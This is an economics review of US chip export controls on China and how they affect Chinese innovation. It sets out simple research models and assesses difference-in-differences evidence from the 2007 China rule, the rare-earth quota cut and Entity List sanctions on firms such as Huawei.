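# Chip Export Controls and Innovation in China: Economic Models and Evidence

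## What the chip controls restrict and how economists model innovation

Chip export controls are US rules that limit sales of advanced semiconductors, and of the machines and software for making them, to buyers in China. Sellers must obtain a licence, which the government may refuse. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, a briefing for Congress, traces the current effort to 2018 and describes its purpose as keeping the US lead in chips and computing while slowing China's development of rival capabilities.

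Economists disagree about how far the controls can do this. The controls take away goods that Chinese engineers use, which should slow their work. They also remove American competitors from the Chinese market, which gives Chinese firms more to gain from developing substitutes. The pace of Chinese innovation therefore depends partly on the policy, and a forecast that leaves this out can get the direction of the effect wrong.

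### Making an AI chip

A chip is a piece of silicon, generally smaller than a postage stamp, with billions of components that store, move and process data, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Logic chips carry out calculations, and memory chips store data. An advanced AI chip usually combines a graphics processing unit (GPU), a logic chip that performs very many calculations at once, with high-bandwidth memory. This memory is made of ordinary working-memory chips, known as DRAM, stacked in layers beside the processor so that data reach it quickly. Developers link thousands of these AI chips to train one AI model, so how fast the chips exchange data matters as well as how fast each one calculates.

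Many chip companies of the 1980s designed and manufactured their own products. The industry has since split into stages, with specialised firms at each (Bown and Wang 2024, *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy*).

| Stage | Work | Leading firms |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers plan the circuits | Nvidia, Broadcom, Qualcomm, Apple (US); MediaTek (Taiwan) |
| Design software | Programs for drawing and checking circuits | Cadence, Synopsys (US); Siemens EDA (Germany) |
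| Equipment | Machines that print, deposit and etch the circuits | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA (US); ASML (Netherlands); Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
| Foundry | Factories that make chips to other firms' designs | TSMC (Taiwan); Samsung (South Korea) |
| Memory | Production of DRAM, including high-bandwidth memory | Samsung, SK Hynix (South Korea); Micron (US) |
| Assembly and packaging | Cutting the finished silicon and enclosing the chips | ASE (Taiwan); Amkor (US); JCET (China) |

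Some of these stages have almost no alternative suppliers. Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing process with a "node" in nanometres, and smaller numbers mean newer generations. Bown and Wang cite industry estimates from 2021 that TSMC had 92 per cent of production below ten nanometres and Samsung had the remaining 8. A leading factory costs more than $20 billion and depends on lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced chips require.

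China accounted for 34 per cent of world chip demand from makers of electronic equipment in 2020, but Bown and Wang identified no stage of the supply chain in which Chinese firms led. They were competitive in assembly and packaging. SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, was several years behind TSMC in logic manufacturing, and Chinese suppliers of chipmaking equipment and design software were weak.

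### The legal tools and the rules up to October 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers the controls. It has two main ways of deciding which sales need a licence. Suppliers need one to sell controlled items to companies and organisations on the Entity List. They also need one to sell any Chinese firm a chip that exceeds a performance threshold, which is a stated level of computing power. Depending on the goods and the buyer, the bureau either reviews each application on its merits or applies a "presumption of denial", under which the applicant should expect a refusal.

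Most advanced chips are made in Taiwan and South Korea, so both methods would miss them if American law applied only within the United States. The law firm Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls over Foreign-Made Items* explains how the regulations have applied abroad for decades. They cover a foreign-made item if it contains more than a minimum share of controlled American content or is the direct product of certain controlled American technology or software. The second provision is the foreign direct product rule. Once the bureau extended it to the output of factories that use American equipment, a foundry had to choose between keeping its American tools and selling to the restricted Chinese buyers.

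That extension came after earlier controls failed to cut off chip supplies to the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. In July 2018 the United States put a 25 per cent tariff on chips from China, and in the same year Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the later rules. Controls on chip sales followed in 2019, when the bureau added Huawei to the Entity List to deny it parts for its 5G network equipment, which American officials saw as a danger to critical infrastructure. According to the economist Chad Bown's *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War* (2020), Huawei then bought its chips from Taiwanese and South Korean companies. On 15 May 2020 the bureau responded with a rule covering chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology or equipment (Morrison Foerster, *The Commerce Department Modifies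 “Direct Product Rule” to Restrict Transfers*).

On 7 October 2022 the bureau moved from individual companies to the country as a whole. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists the main provisions. Sellers now needed a licence to export high-performance computing chips to China, and also to supply any Chinese factory that made:

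- logic chips with modern three-dimensional transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below;
- DRAM with a half-pitch, a measure of the spacing of its circuits, of 18 nanometres or less;
- flash memory, which keeps data without power, with 128 layers or more.

The bureau reviewed licence applications for Chinese-owned factories under a presumption of denial and judged those for multinational companies' factories in China case by case. The rule also barred Americans from helping certain Chinese factories without a licence. In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands adopted similar restrictions on equipment.

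Nvidia soon produced two chips for China, the A800 and H800, that stayed within the limits. According to Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China*, Nvidia slowed the communication between chips, which the 2022 rule limited, and the rule did not limit the computing performance of each processor. The Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap on 17 October 2023. According to its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), it dropped the communication criterion and added a limit on performance density, which is computing power relative to the area of silicon. It also required a licence to sell controlled chips anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there. Later changes include decisions in 2025 and 2026 to license some sales, and a November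 2026 rule on remote access to data centres.

American officials stated more than one aim for the controls. The press releases of 2022 and 2023 cite weapons, military decision-making and surveillance. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, set a broader goal in a September 2022 speech quoted in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*. He said the United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead, but in chips it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the text of the October 2023 chip rule, adds that the bureau did not want to undercut American technological leadership. It also records a constituent's warning, passed on by a member of Congress, that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the space American suppliers left.

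### Technology as a given and technology as a choice

Whether an economic model can account for that warning depends on how it treats technical progress. If technology is exogenous, the economist sets the productivity of Chinese firms, or its growth rate, in advance, and no policy in the model can change it. A control then raises prices and shifts purchases between suppliers but has no effect on Chinese engineering. This simplification is reasonable for the first months after a ban but poor over a decade.

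In models of endogenous innovation, progress results from decisions about research. Suppose a firm spends *R* on research and obtains *a*√*R* innovations on average, each worth *V* to it. The square root gives research diminishing returns, since quadrupling the spending only doubles the innovations. The firm maximizes its expected profit, *aV*√*R* − *R*, by choosing *R* = (*aV*/2)², which yields *a*²*V*/2 innovations on average. A policy can change this number by enlarging the firm's market, which raises *V*, or by making research harder, which lowers *a*.

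### Three routes from a control to innovation

Protected demand encourages Chinese innovation through *V*. When Chinese customers can no longer buy the American chips they preferred, they have to find other suppliers, and Bown and Wang note that many now have an incentive to buy domestic chips. Larger expected sales make a successful product more valuable, so Chinese firms do more research, which economists call the market-size effect. The effect is weaker if customers turn to suppliers in other countries, or if Chinese firms were so far behind that even a captive market would not cover the cost of the research.

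But losing imports also slows innovation by reducing knowledge diffusion. Engineers learn from foreign products by using them, taking them apart and working with their suppliers. There is some evidence of such learning in the chip industry. Bown reports a study by Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow of 32 memory-chip producers between 1974 and 1992, which found that part of what firms learned from production spread to firms in other countries. Diffusion adds a second source of progress to the small model. If *A* is the level of Chinese technology, *F* the level at the frontier and *d* the share of the distance between them that diffusion closes each year, Chinese technology grows by *a*²*V*/2 + *d*(*F* − *A*). A control that lowers *d* therefore slows progress most where Chinese technology is furthest behind the frontier.

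Research also becomes less productive (a lower *a*) when firms lose tools and computing. Process engineers test ideas by running silicon through machines, and AI researchers test theirs by training models. *Balancing the Ledger*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in early 2023 SMIC warned that trouble obtaining key equipment might delay mass production at a $7.6 billion plant by one or two quarters. Such a delay can also slow innovation, because chipmakers learn much of their craft on the production line. A lower *a* reduces innovation, and in the small model a 20 per cent fall in *a* cuts innovation by 36 per cent, because the firm gets less from each unit of spending and therefore also spends less. The value of an innovation would have to rise by 56 per cent to make up the loss. These figures follow from the assumed square root and are not estimates for China.

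A single rule can affect industries differently. A ban on Nvidia's chips protects Chinese chip designers from competition but deprives Chinese AI developers of computing power. Similarly, a ban on foreign chipmaking equipment protects Chinese toolmakers but deprives Chinese chipmakers of tools. Innovation can therefore rise in one industry and fall in the industry that buys from it.

### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

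Research spending measures effort. In the example above, where research is 20 per cent less productive and innovations are 56 per cent more valuable, spending rises by 56 per cent but the number of innovations does not change. Higher research budgets after a control are therefore good evidence that firms have responded to it, but weak evidence that innovation has increased.

Patents come closer to measuring results, but a simple count gives a trivial invention the same weight as a major one. Firms also keep much of their manufacturing know-how secret, so patent counts miss it. Government rewards for patenting can also increase applications without producing more useful ideas.

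The level of technology is what firms can make, at what cost and how reliably. For a foundry, this includes the yield, the share of chips from each batch that work. The technology gap is the distance between that level and the leader's, and it can move differently from the level because controls also affect the leader. In *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* (2026), Bloomfield and Gordon, two American law professors, apply the market-size effect to American companies. Chinese orders made up more than 20 per cent of sales at Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm in 2022, and they describe the loss of such sales as a tax on American research. They accept the objection that chip factories are already full, so that in the short run Chinese orders raise prices and not output, but argue that research plans depend on the size of the market years ahead.

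Suppose American technology would reach 100 on some index and Chinese technology 70 without controls, but 94 and 66 with them. The controls would leave China worse off in absolute terms but narrow the gap from 30 to 28. Someone concerned with which weapons China can build would count this as a success, but it would fail Sullivan's standard of the largest possible lead.

### How economists estimate the effect

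Any claim that the controls sped up or slowed innovation depends on a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened under a different policy. That estimate is unusually hard to make for China because the government adopted a national plan for the chip industry in 2014, years before the main controls, and has backed it with a state investment fund that has raised tens of billions of dollars. Some of the research done after October 2022 would have happened anyway.

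A difference-in-differences study uses firms unaffected by a policy to estimate how the affected firms would have done without it. If affected firms go from 10 patents a year to 16, and similar unaffected firms go from 10 to 13, the estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, or 3 patents a year. The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the policy. It suits the Entity List, which names some firms and leaves out similar ones. A country-wide ban is harder to study this way because few comparable Chinese firms escape it, and even those that do may gain customers or lose engineers as a result.

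A general equilibrium model accounts for such knock-on effects by letting prices, wages, production and trade in all markets adjust together. If Chinese chip firms expand their research, for example, they may draw engineers away from other industries, and the model includes those industries' losses. Economists can run the model with and without a control and compare the results, even for policies that no government has tried. The results depend on the model's equations and the numbers used in them. A model cannot show a market-size effect if it omits research, or a loss of foreign knowledge if it omits diffusion.

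## The 2007 China rule: what Chinese firms did when imports were cut

In June 2007, fifteen years before the country-wide chip controls, an American export rule affected some Chinese firms but not other, similar ones. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, compared the two groups in a difference-in-differences study to estimate how firms responded to losing access to American goods. They found that the affected firms imported much less and patented much more.

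### The rule and its shortened list

The "China Military Catch-All Rule" covered dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications, in about 20 product areas, including aircraft engines, lasers, underwater systems, inertial navigation and some telecommunications equipment. American firms had previously shipped these goods to China freely. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007), which set out the rule, required a licence only if the seller knew, or had reason to know, that the buyer would put the goods to military use.

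The bureau had published a longer draft list in July 2006. After receiving 57 public comments, it reviewed each item, giving most weight to military usefulness. It also considered how much of the item American firms sold to China and whether China could get it from other sources, giving more weight to production inside China than in allied countries. The bureau cut the list from 47 legal classifications to 31, removing items with limited military use, ample foreign supply and large commercial sales.

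Customs statistics do not use the bureau's classifications, so Liu and colleagues matched the physical goods to six-digit customs codes. The draft corresponds to 77 codes. The bureau controlled 59 of them and dropped 18. Some of the dropped products are closely related to controlled ones. For example, the bureau dropped optical instruments for inspecting wafers but kept instruments for checking semiconductor wafers.

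The translation also covers far more goods than the law did. The 59 codes include portable computers, ball bearings and headphones of every quality, sold to any buyer. These goods made up an average of 6.2 per cent of China's imports from the United States between 2000 and 2006. That share would be worth roughly $3 billion a year at the 2006 level of trade implied by China Business Review's *The Struggles of Shipping Dual-Use Goods to China*. The bureau expected only about $5 million of goods a year to need new licences.

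### How the study compares firms

Liu and colleagues combined customs records, a government survey of large manufacturers and Chinese patent applications for the years 2000 to 2013, leaving out 2010 because of problems with that year's survey. They counted a firm as treated if it had imported any of the 59 controlled products before 2007. The control group consists of firms that had imported at least one of the 18 dropped products and none of the controlled ones. The two groups together contain 10,382 firms. The main regression is:

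*y*(*f*,*c*,*t*) = β × *Treat*(*f*) × *Post*(*t*) + θ(*f*) + θ(*c*,*t*) + δ(*t*) × *X*(*f*) + ε(*f*,*c*,*t*)

Here *y* is an outcome, such as patent applications, for firm *f* in county *c* and year *t*. *Treat* equals one for treated firms and zero for control firms, and *Post* equals one from 2007 onwards. The coefficient β measures how much more the outcome changed at treated firms than at control firms.

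The remaining terms remove other explanations for the difference:

- θ(*f*) is a separate constant for each firm (a fixed effect), which absorbs permanent differences such as size.
- θ(*c*,*t*) is a constant for each county in each year. It absorbs local booms and local subsidies.
- *X*(*f*) holds the firm's average sales growth, research spending, patents and inventors before 2007. The multiplier δ(*t*) lets these characteristics matter more in some years than in others, since firms that already did a lot of research might have pulled ahead anyway.
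- ε is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

To test for earlier trends, the study replaces the single β with a separate coefficient for each year, measured relative to 2006. If the two groups were on parallel trends, the coefficients for the years before 2007 should be close to zero. They are for research spending and patents. But imports of controlled goods were rising slightly faster at treated firms before 2007, and Liu and colleagues suggest that these firms may have anticipated the rule.

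### What changed after 2007

The table gives estimates for importers and, in its last row, for their Chinese suppliers. "Related" patents cover controlled technologies. Liu and colleagues identified them by using a language model to match patent classes to product descriptions, then checking the matches by hand. Active inventors are the people named on a firm's patent applications in a given year.

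| Outcome | Share of firms with any, before 2007 | Change in that share (points) | Baseline for the percentage | Change in amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled imports from the US | 27% | −18.2 | 3.69 | −89.5% |
| Controlled imports from all countries | 53% | −10.1 | 8.03 | −55.4% |
| Research spending | 32% | +3.6 | 2.43 | +49.1% |
| All patent applications | 12% | +2.8 | 0.24 | +41.3% |
| Related patent applications | 2% | +1.1 | 0.04 | +65.1% |
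| Other patent applications | 12% | +2.9 | 0.23 | +41.6% |
| Active inventors | 14% | +2.3 | 0.31 | +30.4% |
| Suppliers' related patent applications | 2% | +4.4 | 0.02 | +361% |

Treated firms hardly changed the value of controlled goods they bought from countries other than the United States, so trade diversion did little to replace the lost American sales.

The percentages need some care because they are calculated from transformed data. In most years most firms applied for no patents, and firms reported no research spending in about two thirds of the yearly observations before 2007. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so Liu and colleagues used the inverse hyperbolic sine, ln(*y* + √(*y*² + 1)), which is zero when *y* is zero and behaves like a logarithm when *y* is large. The baselines in the table are averages of these transformed values. To get a percentage, the study adds the estimated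 effect to the baseline, converts the sum and the baseline back to the original scale, and calculates the percentage difference between them. For all patents, a baseline of 0.24 and an effect of 0.096 give the 41.3 per cent increase.

*Logs with zeros?* (2022), a paper on this family of methods, argues that researchers should not read such results as percentages. When a policy moves some firms from zero to a positive amount, the estimated effect depends on the unit of measurement. Here the share of firms with research spending rose by 3.6 points, so if the study had recorded the same spending in a unit a thousand times smaller, the 49 per cent would have become roughly 90. The changes in shares do not depend on the unit, and they are more modest. Out of every hundred treated firms, three or four more did research in a given year and about three more applied for a patent.

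Related patents grew by a larger percentage than others, but from such a low base that other patents account for most of the extra applications. Liu and colleagues conclude that firms adapted in many ways beyond replacing the imports they had lost. The breadth of the increase is also consistent with the treated firms innovating more even without the rule.

Non-state firms drove the response, partly because they make up nearly the whole sample, with 70,311 yearly observations compared with 972 for state-owned firms. For state-owned firms, the estimated change in the share with any patent is 2.1 percentage points with a standard error of 12.5, so the true change could be a large rise or a large fall. The share applying for patents rose by 5.9 points among firms that had applied before 2007 and by 1.5 points among those that had not. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning how to patent has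 a fixed cost.

### The size of the import shock

An 89.5 per cent fall in imports is surprising for a rule that the bureau expected to affect only $5 million of trade. One explanation is that exporters overreacted. Liu and colleagues report that many American firms, especially small ones, could not work out their customers' ties to the military and avoided any sale that might bring a penalty. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a study of the 2014 American restrictions on exports to Russia, similarly found that affected firms also sold less of other products and less to other countries.

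But part of the fall comes from how the study defines its groups. Every treated firm had imported a controlled product at least once before 2007, and no control firm had. A factory that bought one American lathe in 2004 and did not need another would count as treated, and its imports would drop after 2006 with or without the rule. Control firms' imports of these products started at zero, so they could only rise. Both patterns exaggerate the fall, and both would begin in 2007, the same year as the rule.

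An alternative estimate in the study's appendix avoids much of this problem by comparing controlled products with dropped ones. In that comparison, the chance that a firm imported a given product from the United States fell by 5 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. The value of those imports fell by roughly 40 per cent using the study's own conversion method, but that estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level. American sales probably fell, but by much less than the headline figure. The innovation estimates do not have this problem, because the study did not sort firms by their patents. But a smaller fall in imports makes it harder to believe that the rule caused all of the 41 per cent rise in patenting.

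Imports of goods under the controlled customs codes also continued after 2007. Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to the validated end-user programme, which let approved Chinese buyers import without individual licences. But according to China Business Review, trade under the programme was still negligible two years after it began, and some approved buyers had not used it. A better explanation is that the codes are broad, and most of the goods in them never needed a licence.

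### Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods

Chinese firms that made the controlled goods stood to gain customers, so the market-size effect should appear among them. Liu and colleagues identified these firms from value-added tax invoices, which record sales between companies. They counted a firm as a treated supplier if it sold to a treated importer and belonged to an industry that makes controlled products. Control suppliers met the same two conditions for control importers and the dropped products. The sample has 1,321 treated suppliers and 677 control suppliers.

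The 361 per cent increase in suppliers' related patents amounts to about seven more applications a year for every hundred suppliers. Their research spending and other patents did not change significantly. This is what we would expect if suppliers had moved their engineers to products that American firms no longer sold.

The evidence on suppliers is weaker than the evidence on importers. The invoices begin only in 2014, so the study uses suppliers' customers in that year to reconstruct who supplied whom before 2007. The data therefore include firms that developed a good substitute after the rule and won customers with it, but may miss firms that tried and failed. Also, machine tool makers routinely patent machine tools, while textile machinery makers rarely do. Chinese patenting was booming in these years, which would have raised patents in controlled technologies faster among treated suppliers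 even without the rule.

### Are the two groups comparable?

The bureau did not choose the dropped products at random. It tended to keep goods that were militarily useful and hard to get elsewhere, so importers of controlled goods may have worked in fields where Chinese research was about to grow for other reasons, such as government policy. The controlled codes include many aircraft engines, numerically controlled machine tools and kinds of telecommunications equipment. If Beijing increased its support for research in those fields after 2007, these importers would have innovated more even without the American rule. The county-by-year constants account for the effects of local programmes, but not of national ones aimed at an industry. Liu and colleagues added controls for ownership, market concentration, trade and tariffs, and the results barely changed, but none of these controls measures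 research subsidies.

They also ran two checks on the choice of control group. In the first, they paired each treated firm with a control firm that had a nearly identical estimated chance of being treated, given its size, productivity, research, patents and growth before 2007. The increase in patenting is larger in this comparison, with the share of firms applying for patents up by 5.3 percentage points, but the increase in research spending is smaller and no longer significant. Before 2007, 83 per cent of the matched firms did research and 59 per cent applied for patents, against 32 and 12 per cent in the main sample, so the check mainly concerns firms that were already doing research.

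The second check, synthetic difference-in-differences, gives more weight to the control firms and earlier years that best reproduce the treated firms' path before the rule. It relaxes the assumption of parallel trends but can only use firms with complete records, which cuts the sample by about two thirds. The amount of research spending still rises significantly, but the estimated effect on total patents halves and is no longer significant. Liu and colleagues attribute the loss of precision to the smaller sample. Related patents are the only measure of innovation that stays significant in every version of both checks, though in one case only at the 10 per cent level.

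Neither check can adjust for research support that began after 2007. The main estimates are also probably less precise than they look, because the study calculates its margins of error as if each firm had received a separate shock, when thousands of firms were exposed to shocks to the same 77 products. A slump in demand for one type of machine during the 2008 recession, for example, would have hit all its importers together. The product-level import estimates do account for this, and only three of the six are statistically significant even at the 10 per cent level.

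### What the extra patents were worth

Even if the rule caused the extra patents, the usual weaknesses of patent counts are serious here. The count includes both invention patents and utility patents, a lighter category meant for modest improvements, and local governments across China had been subsidising applications since about 1999. Liu and colleagues tested whether firms were simply copying foreign technology. Since 2008 Chinese law has barred patents on anything already known abroad, and the number of applications that later became granted invention patents also rose after 2007. Plain copying is therefore an unlikely explanation, though a patented invention can be new without being useful.

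The quality of the average Chinese patent was falling at the time. *The Anatomy of Chinese Innovation* (2025), by Boeing, Brandt and colleagues, used a language model to convert the text of every Chinese invention patent into numbers, then scored each patent's importance by how well it anticipated the direction of later patents in its field. An earlier version by Boeing and colleagues (2024) found that average importance fell from 2000 to 2010, which covers most of the period in the study of the 2007 rule. The number of breakthrough patents kept growing, but by the end of the 2010s it was growing at a quarter to a third of its earlier rate. Patents from private companies were less important than those from state-owned companies in almost every year, and private companies accounted for nearly all of the measured response to the China rule. These are national averages, so the firms affected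 by the rule may have done better.

Treated firms' sales fell by 3.4 per cent and their capital by 5.7 per cent relative to the control group, with no significant change in profits or employment. Liu and colleagues did not estimate the effect on productivity and leave open whether the new research raised it. The firms may have spent more on research only to recover part of what they had lost, and in some economic models research rises while the level of technology falls.

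### French cotton and rare earths

Two other supply interruptions have longer or fuller records. Juhász (2018), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, studied cotton spinning in the French Empire during the Napoleonic Wars, when France blockaded British trade. Before the blockade, French spinners could not compete with Britain's mechanised industry. The blockade protected some regions better than others, for reasons unrelated to their economic prospects. To measure the effect, Juhász collected data from hundreds of hand-written archival sources and thousands of shipping bulletins, as described in *What the Napoleonic wars teach us about protectionism* (Juhász, 2015).

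The better-protected regions expanded mechanised spinning more and stayed ahead in it long after the wars. Their industry also produced more per person until the second half of the nineteenth century. Martín Espejo (2026) describes today's advanced-technology controls as a modern version of Napoleon's policy. The analogy works for protected demand, since local producers gained customers in both cases. But French spinners were adopting an existing technology with cheap machines, while the chip controls cut off the supply of machines as well as competing products.

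China itself imposed the other restriction. In July 2010 it cut its export quota for rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, catalysts and electronics, by 72 per cent for the rest of the year. Prices rose between 10-fold and 45-fold. Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, compared industries that relied heavily on hard-to-replace rare earths with those that relied on them less. Outside China, an industry whose exposure was one standard deviation higher obtained 7.4 per cent more patents for using rare earths efficiently or doing without them. Its exports grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster, and productivity also grew faster in the more exposed industries.

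New mines took years to open, so the quickest response was to use less rare-earth material. A South Korean company, for example, patented a position sensor that needed no rare-earth magnets, citing the magnets' price. In Alfaro and colleagues' model of the episode, industries outside China that depend on rare earths shrink relative to others if technology is fixed, but expand if firms can redirect their research. The rare-earth evidence for useful innovation is stronger than the 2007 study's because it includes productivity and exports. But many of the affected companies were already among the world's most advanced, and they had lost only one material, often used in tiny amounts.

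### Why chips may be harder

Chinese firms also kept access to most of the imports they needed under the 2007 rule. Civilian buyers could legally import the controlled goods, and some European governments had said they would not adopt a matching rule. Engineers could keep learning from foreign machines, so knowledge diffusion continued. In April 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) tightened the rule by broadening its definition of military use to cover any item that supports the operation or upkeep of military goods. The October 2022 controls went much further because they applied regardless of what the chips were for, and allied governments followed.

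A leading-edge chip factory needs lithography, etching, deposition and measuring machines that all work to the same fine tolerances. Suppose, for illustration, that a Chinese firm has a 70 per cent chance of finding an adequate substitute for any one missing input, independently of the others. If five inputs are missing and it needs them all, its chance of success is about 17 per cent. Losing several inputs at once also weakens the incentive to do research on any one of them. A company that develops a good etching machine gains few customers at the leading edge if the factories there still have no lithography machines.

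Factories that make older chips need less demanding tools, so a Chinese toolmaker can sell to them while it improves. The Chinese chip market is far larger than the market for most of the goods on the 2007 list, so a successful substitute earns more. Government funding for several tools at once can reduce the risk that one missing machine makes the others unsaleable, but engineers still have to make each tool work.

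## The Entity List: innovation in Chinese firms named by Washington

Unlike the 2007 rule, which covered a list of products, the Entity List restricts sales to specific buyers. A supplier needs a licence to sell a listed company nearly anything that American export rules cover. Covington's *Commerce Department Adds Huawei and 68 Huawei Affiliates to Entity List* (2019) explains that this includes ordinary, non-sensitive goods.

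The two kinds of control give different companies a reason to innovate. If a product control works, every Chinese buyer loses the American product, and a Chinese company that develops a substitute can sell it to all of them. When Washington names a firm, its domestic rivals can still buy American goods, so the new demand for substitutes comes only from the named firm. That firm loses American inputs and research partners at once, which makes its research less productive. It may also lose customers to its rivals if its products get worse without American parts, so it may earn less from a successful invention unless the invention replaces something it can no longer buy.

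### Huawei, 2019 to 2020

The Bureau of Industry and Security added Huawei and 68 affiliates outside the United States, including its chip design company HiSilicon, to the Entity List on 16 May 2019. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) cites an American indictment that accused Huawei of supplying goods and financial services to Iran without a licence. The bureau reviewed licence applications under a presumption of denial, but a temporary licence let suppliers keep supporting existing Huawei networks and phones.

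Google could no longer provide its services to Huawei, which hurt Huawei's smartphone business and led the company to develop its own operating system, according to *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024). Huawei could still get chips from foreign factories. The May 2020 rule restricted only chips made to Huawei's own designs. Norton Rose Fulbright's *US restricts export to Huawei of certain items* notes that factories could ship even these chips until 14 September 2020 if they were already in production.

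On 17 August 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the condition about who had designed the chip. Under its *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), a foreign factory that used American equipment needed a licence for any chip going into a Huawei product, and for any sale in which Huawei took part. An industry association asked the bureau to exempt older chips, such as those made at 28 or 130 nanometres. The bureau refused, but it agreed to judge applications case by case if the chips could only support equipment below the 5G level. It also ended most of the temporary licence and added 38 more affiliates to the list, which brought the number of Huawei entities on it to 153.

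Huawei's research spending kept rising after the listing. According to *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025), a discussion paper from Japan's Institute of Developing Economies that uses the company's annual reports, Huawei spent 59.6 billion yuan in 2015, 101.5 billion in 2018, 131.6 billion in 2019 and 161.5 billion in 2022. Spending grew by about 19 per cent a year before the listing, by 30 per cent in 2019, and by only about 7 per cent a year after that. Huawei might have spent even more without the sanctions, since they cut its sales and profits, but one company's record isn't enough to tell. The chips Huawei has sold since 2023 are better evidence of what the research achieved.

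### Patents and American co-inventors

Cao and colleagues searched a worldwide patent database for companies on the Entity List and identified 182, including subsidiaries and affiliates. For example, after the bureau named the state aerospace group CASIC in 2018, the researchers counted every associated company as sanctioned. Their main estimates cover companies the bureau named between 2013 and 2019.

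Before 2018, the listed companies filed an average of 81 patents a year, compared with 14 for other Chinese companies in the data. Cao and colleagues therefore matched each listed company with an unlisted one in the same sector that had a similar patent history, and weighted the matched companies to make the two groups more alike. After matching and weighting, the pre-listing averages were 31 patents a year for the listed companies and 28 for the unlisted ones.

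Named companies then filed 9.9 per cent fewer invention patents than the comparison group. To measure quality, the study weighted each patent by its citations over three years, relative to similar patents from the same year. The weighted total fell by 14.0 per cent. The larger fall suggests that average patent quality also declined, but the gap between the two estimates is small compared with their margins of error. Patent applications abroad fell by about 16 per cent, though a company that has lost foreign customers also has less reason to patent abroad.

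The size of the effect is uncertain. The estimated fall in total patents is about 24 per cent under a second method, designed for policies that reach firms in different years, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 6 to 38 per cent. The follow-up is also short, because the patent records are complete only up to about autumn 2020. The database dates from spring 2022, and China's patent office can keep applications confidential for 18 months.

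The loss came entirely from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. Their patents fell by about 19 per cent, while those of other named companies rose by about 56 per cent. The size of that rise is sensitive to how the study treats years with no patents. Among companies that filed at least one patent in a given year, the rise is 10 per cent and not statistically significant.

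Lost collaboration is a plausible cause, since named companies had fewer American co-inventors per patent after the listing. But American and Chinese researchers were collaborating less anyway, partly because of the China Initiative, a US Justice Department campaign against espionage and the theft of trade secrets. The study's equation has no separate term for unnamed companies with American partners, so the estimated effect of the Entity List may include some of this wider decline.

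The estimated fall is under 1 per cent for the tenth of companies in each industry with the most accumulated patents, compared with about 15 per cent for the rest. We would expect this if the main damage came from reduced knowledge diffusion, because the companies with the most patents had more knowledge of their own and less need of foreign knowledge.

Companies not on the list did not gain on average. Those working in the same technology fields as important listed companies filed about 7 per cent fewer patents, and this loss was also concentrated among companies with earlier American co-inventors. Patenting rose in other fields that supplied ideas to the sanctioned fields and fell in those that built on the sanctioned fields' ideas. The estimated change was about 5 per cent in each case when sanctioned fields accounted for a tenth of the relevant citations. The increase in the supplying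 fields resembles the response of Chinese suppliers after 2007, but it does not appear in high-technology patents.

### More applications, fewer quick grants

*Trading Quality for Quantity?* (*Sustainability*, 2025) reports that named companies applied for more patents. It covers 2,891 manufacturers traded on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges from 2015 to 2023. The treated group is the companies named from 2018 onwards and their traded subsidiaries and holding companies. The aircraft group AVIC, for example, is not traded but controls 14 companies that are. The other manufacturers form the comparison group.

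Named companies increased their applications for invention patents by about 28 per cent. The study measured quality by the share of applications granted within 18 months, which fell by 3.6 to 3.9 percentage points, from an average of about 9 per cent across all the companies. If a company at that average went from 100 applications to 128, its quick grants would fall from nine to about seven. Adding weak applications while research stayed the same would lower the share but not the number of quick grants, so either the research got worse or the patent office treated the applications differently.

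The second explanation, slow examination, is a serious possibility. China introduced fast-track examination in 2017 for high-quality patents and patents in core industries, so a quick grant partly reflects government priorities. The share granted quickly fell mainly outside the digital technologies that industrial policy favours, which could reflect weaker inventions or a longer wait for examination. It also fell only at state-owned companies, although private companies increased their applications too. But the share of applications granted by June 2025, a broader measure, also fell by about 8 percentage points, so slow examination is less likely to explain the whole decline.

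Named companies also filed more patent applications per yuan of research spending, and their patents covered a narrower range of technologies. *Trading Quality for Quantity?* suggests that some companies file patents to impress officials, or to protect themselves against lawsuits before a technology is ready. More applications per yuan would then mean that companies were filing more readily, rather than doing more productive research.

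### Why the estimates disagree

Several other studies report increases in innovation or research. Anwar, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that the Entity List stimulated innovation at named companies and in their industries. Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, found increases in patent applications and research inputs between 2017 and 2022. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, estimated that research spending relative to a company's size rose by 16.58 per cent in the year after the company was named.

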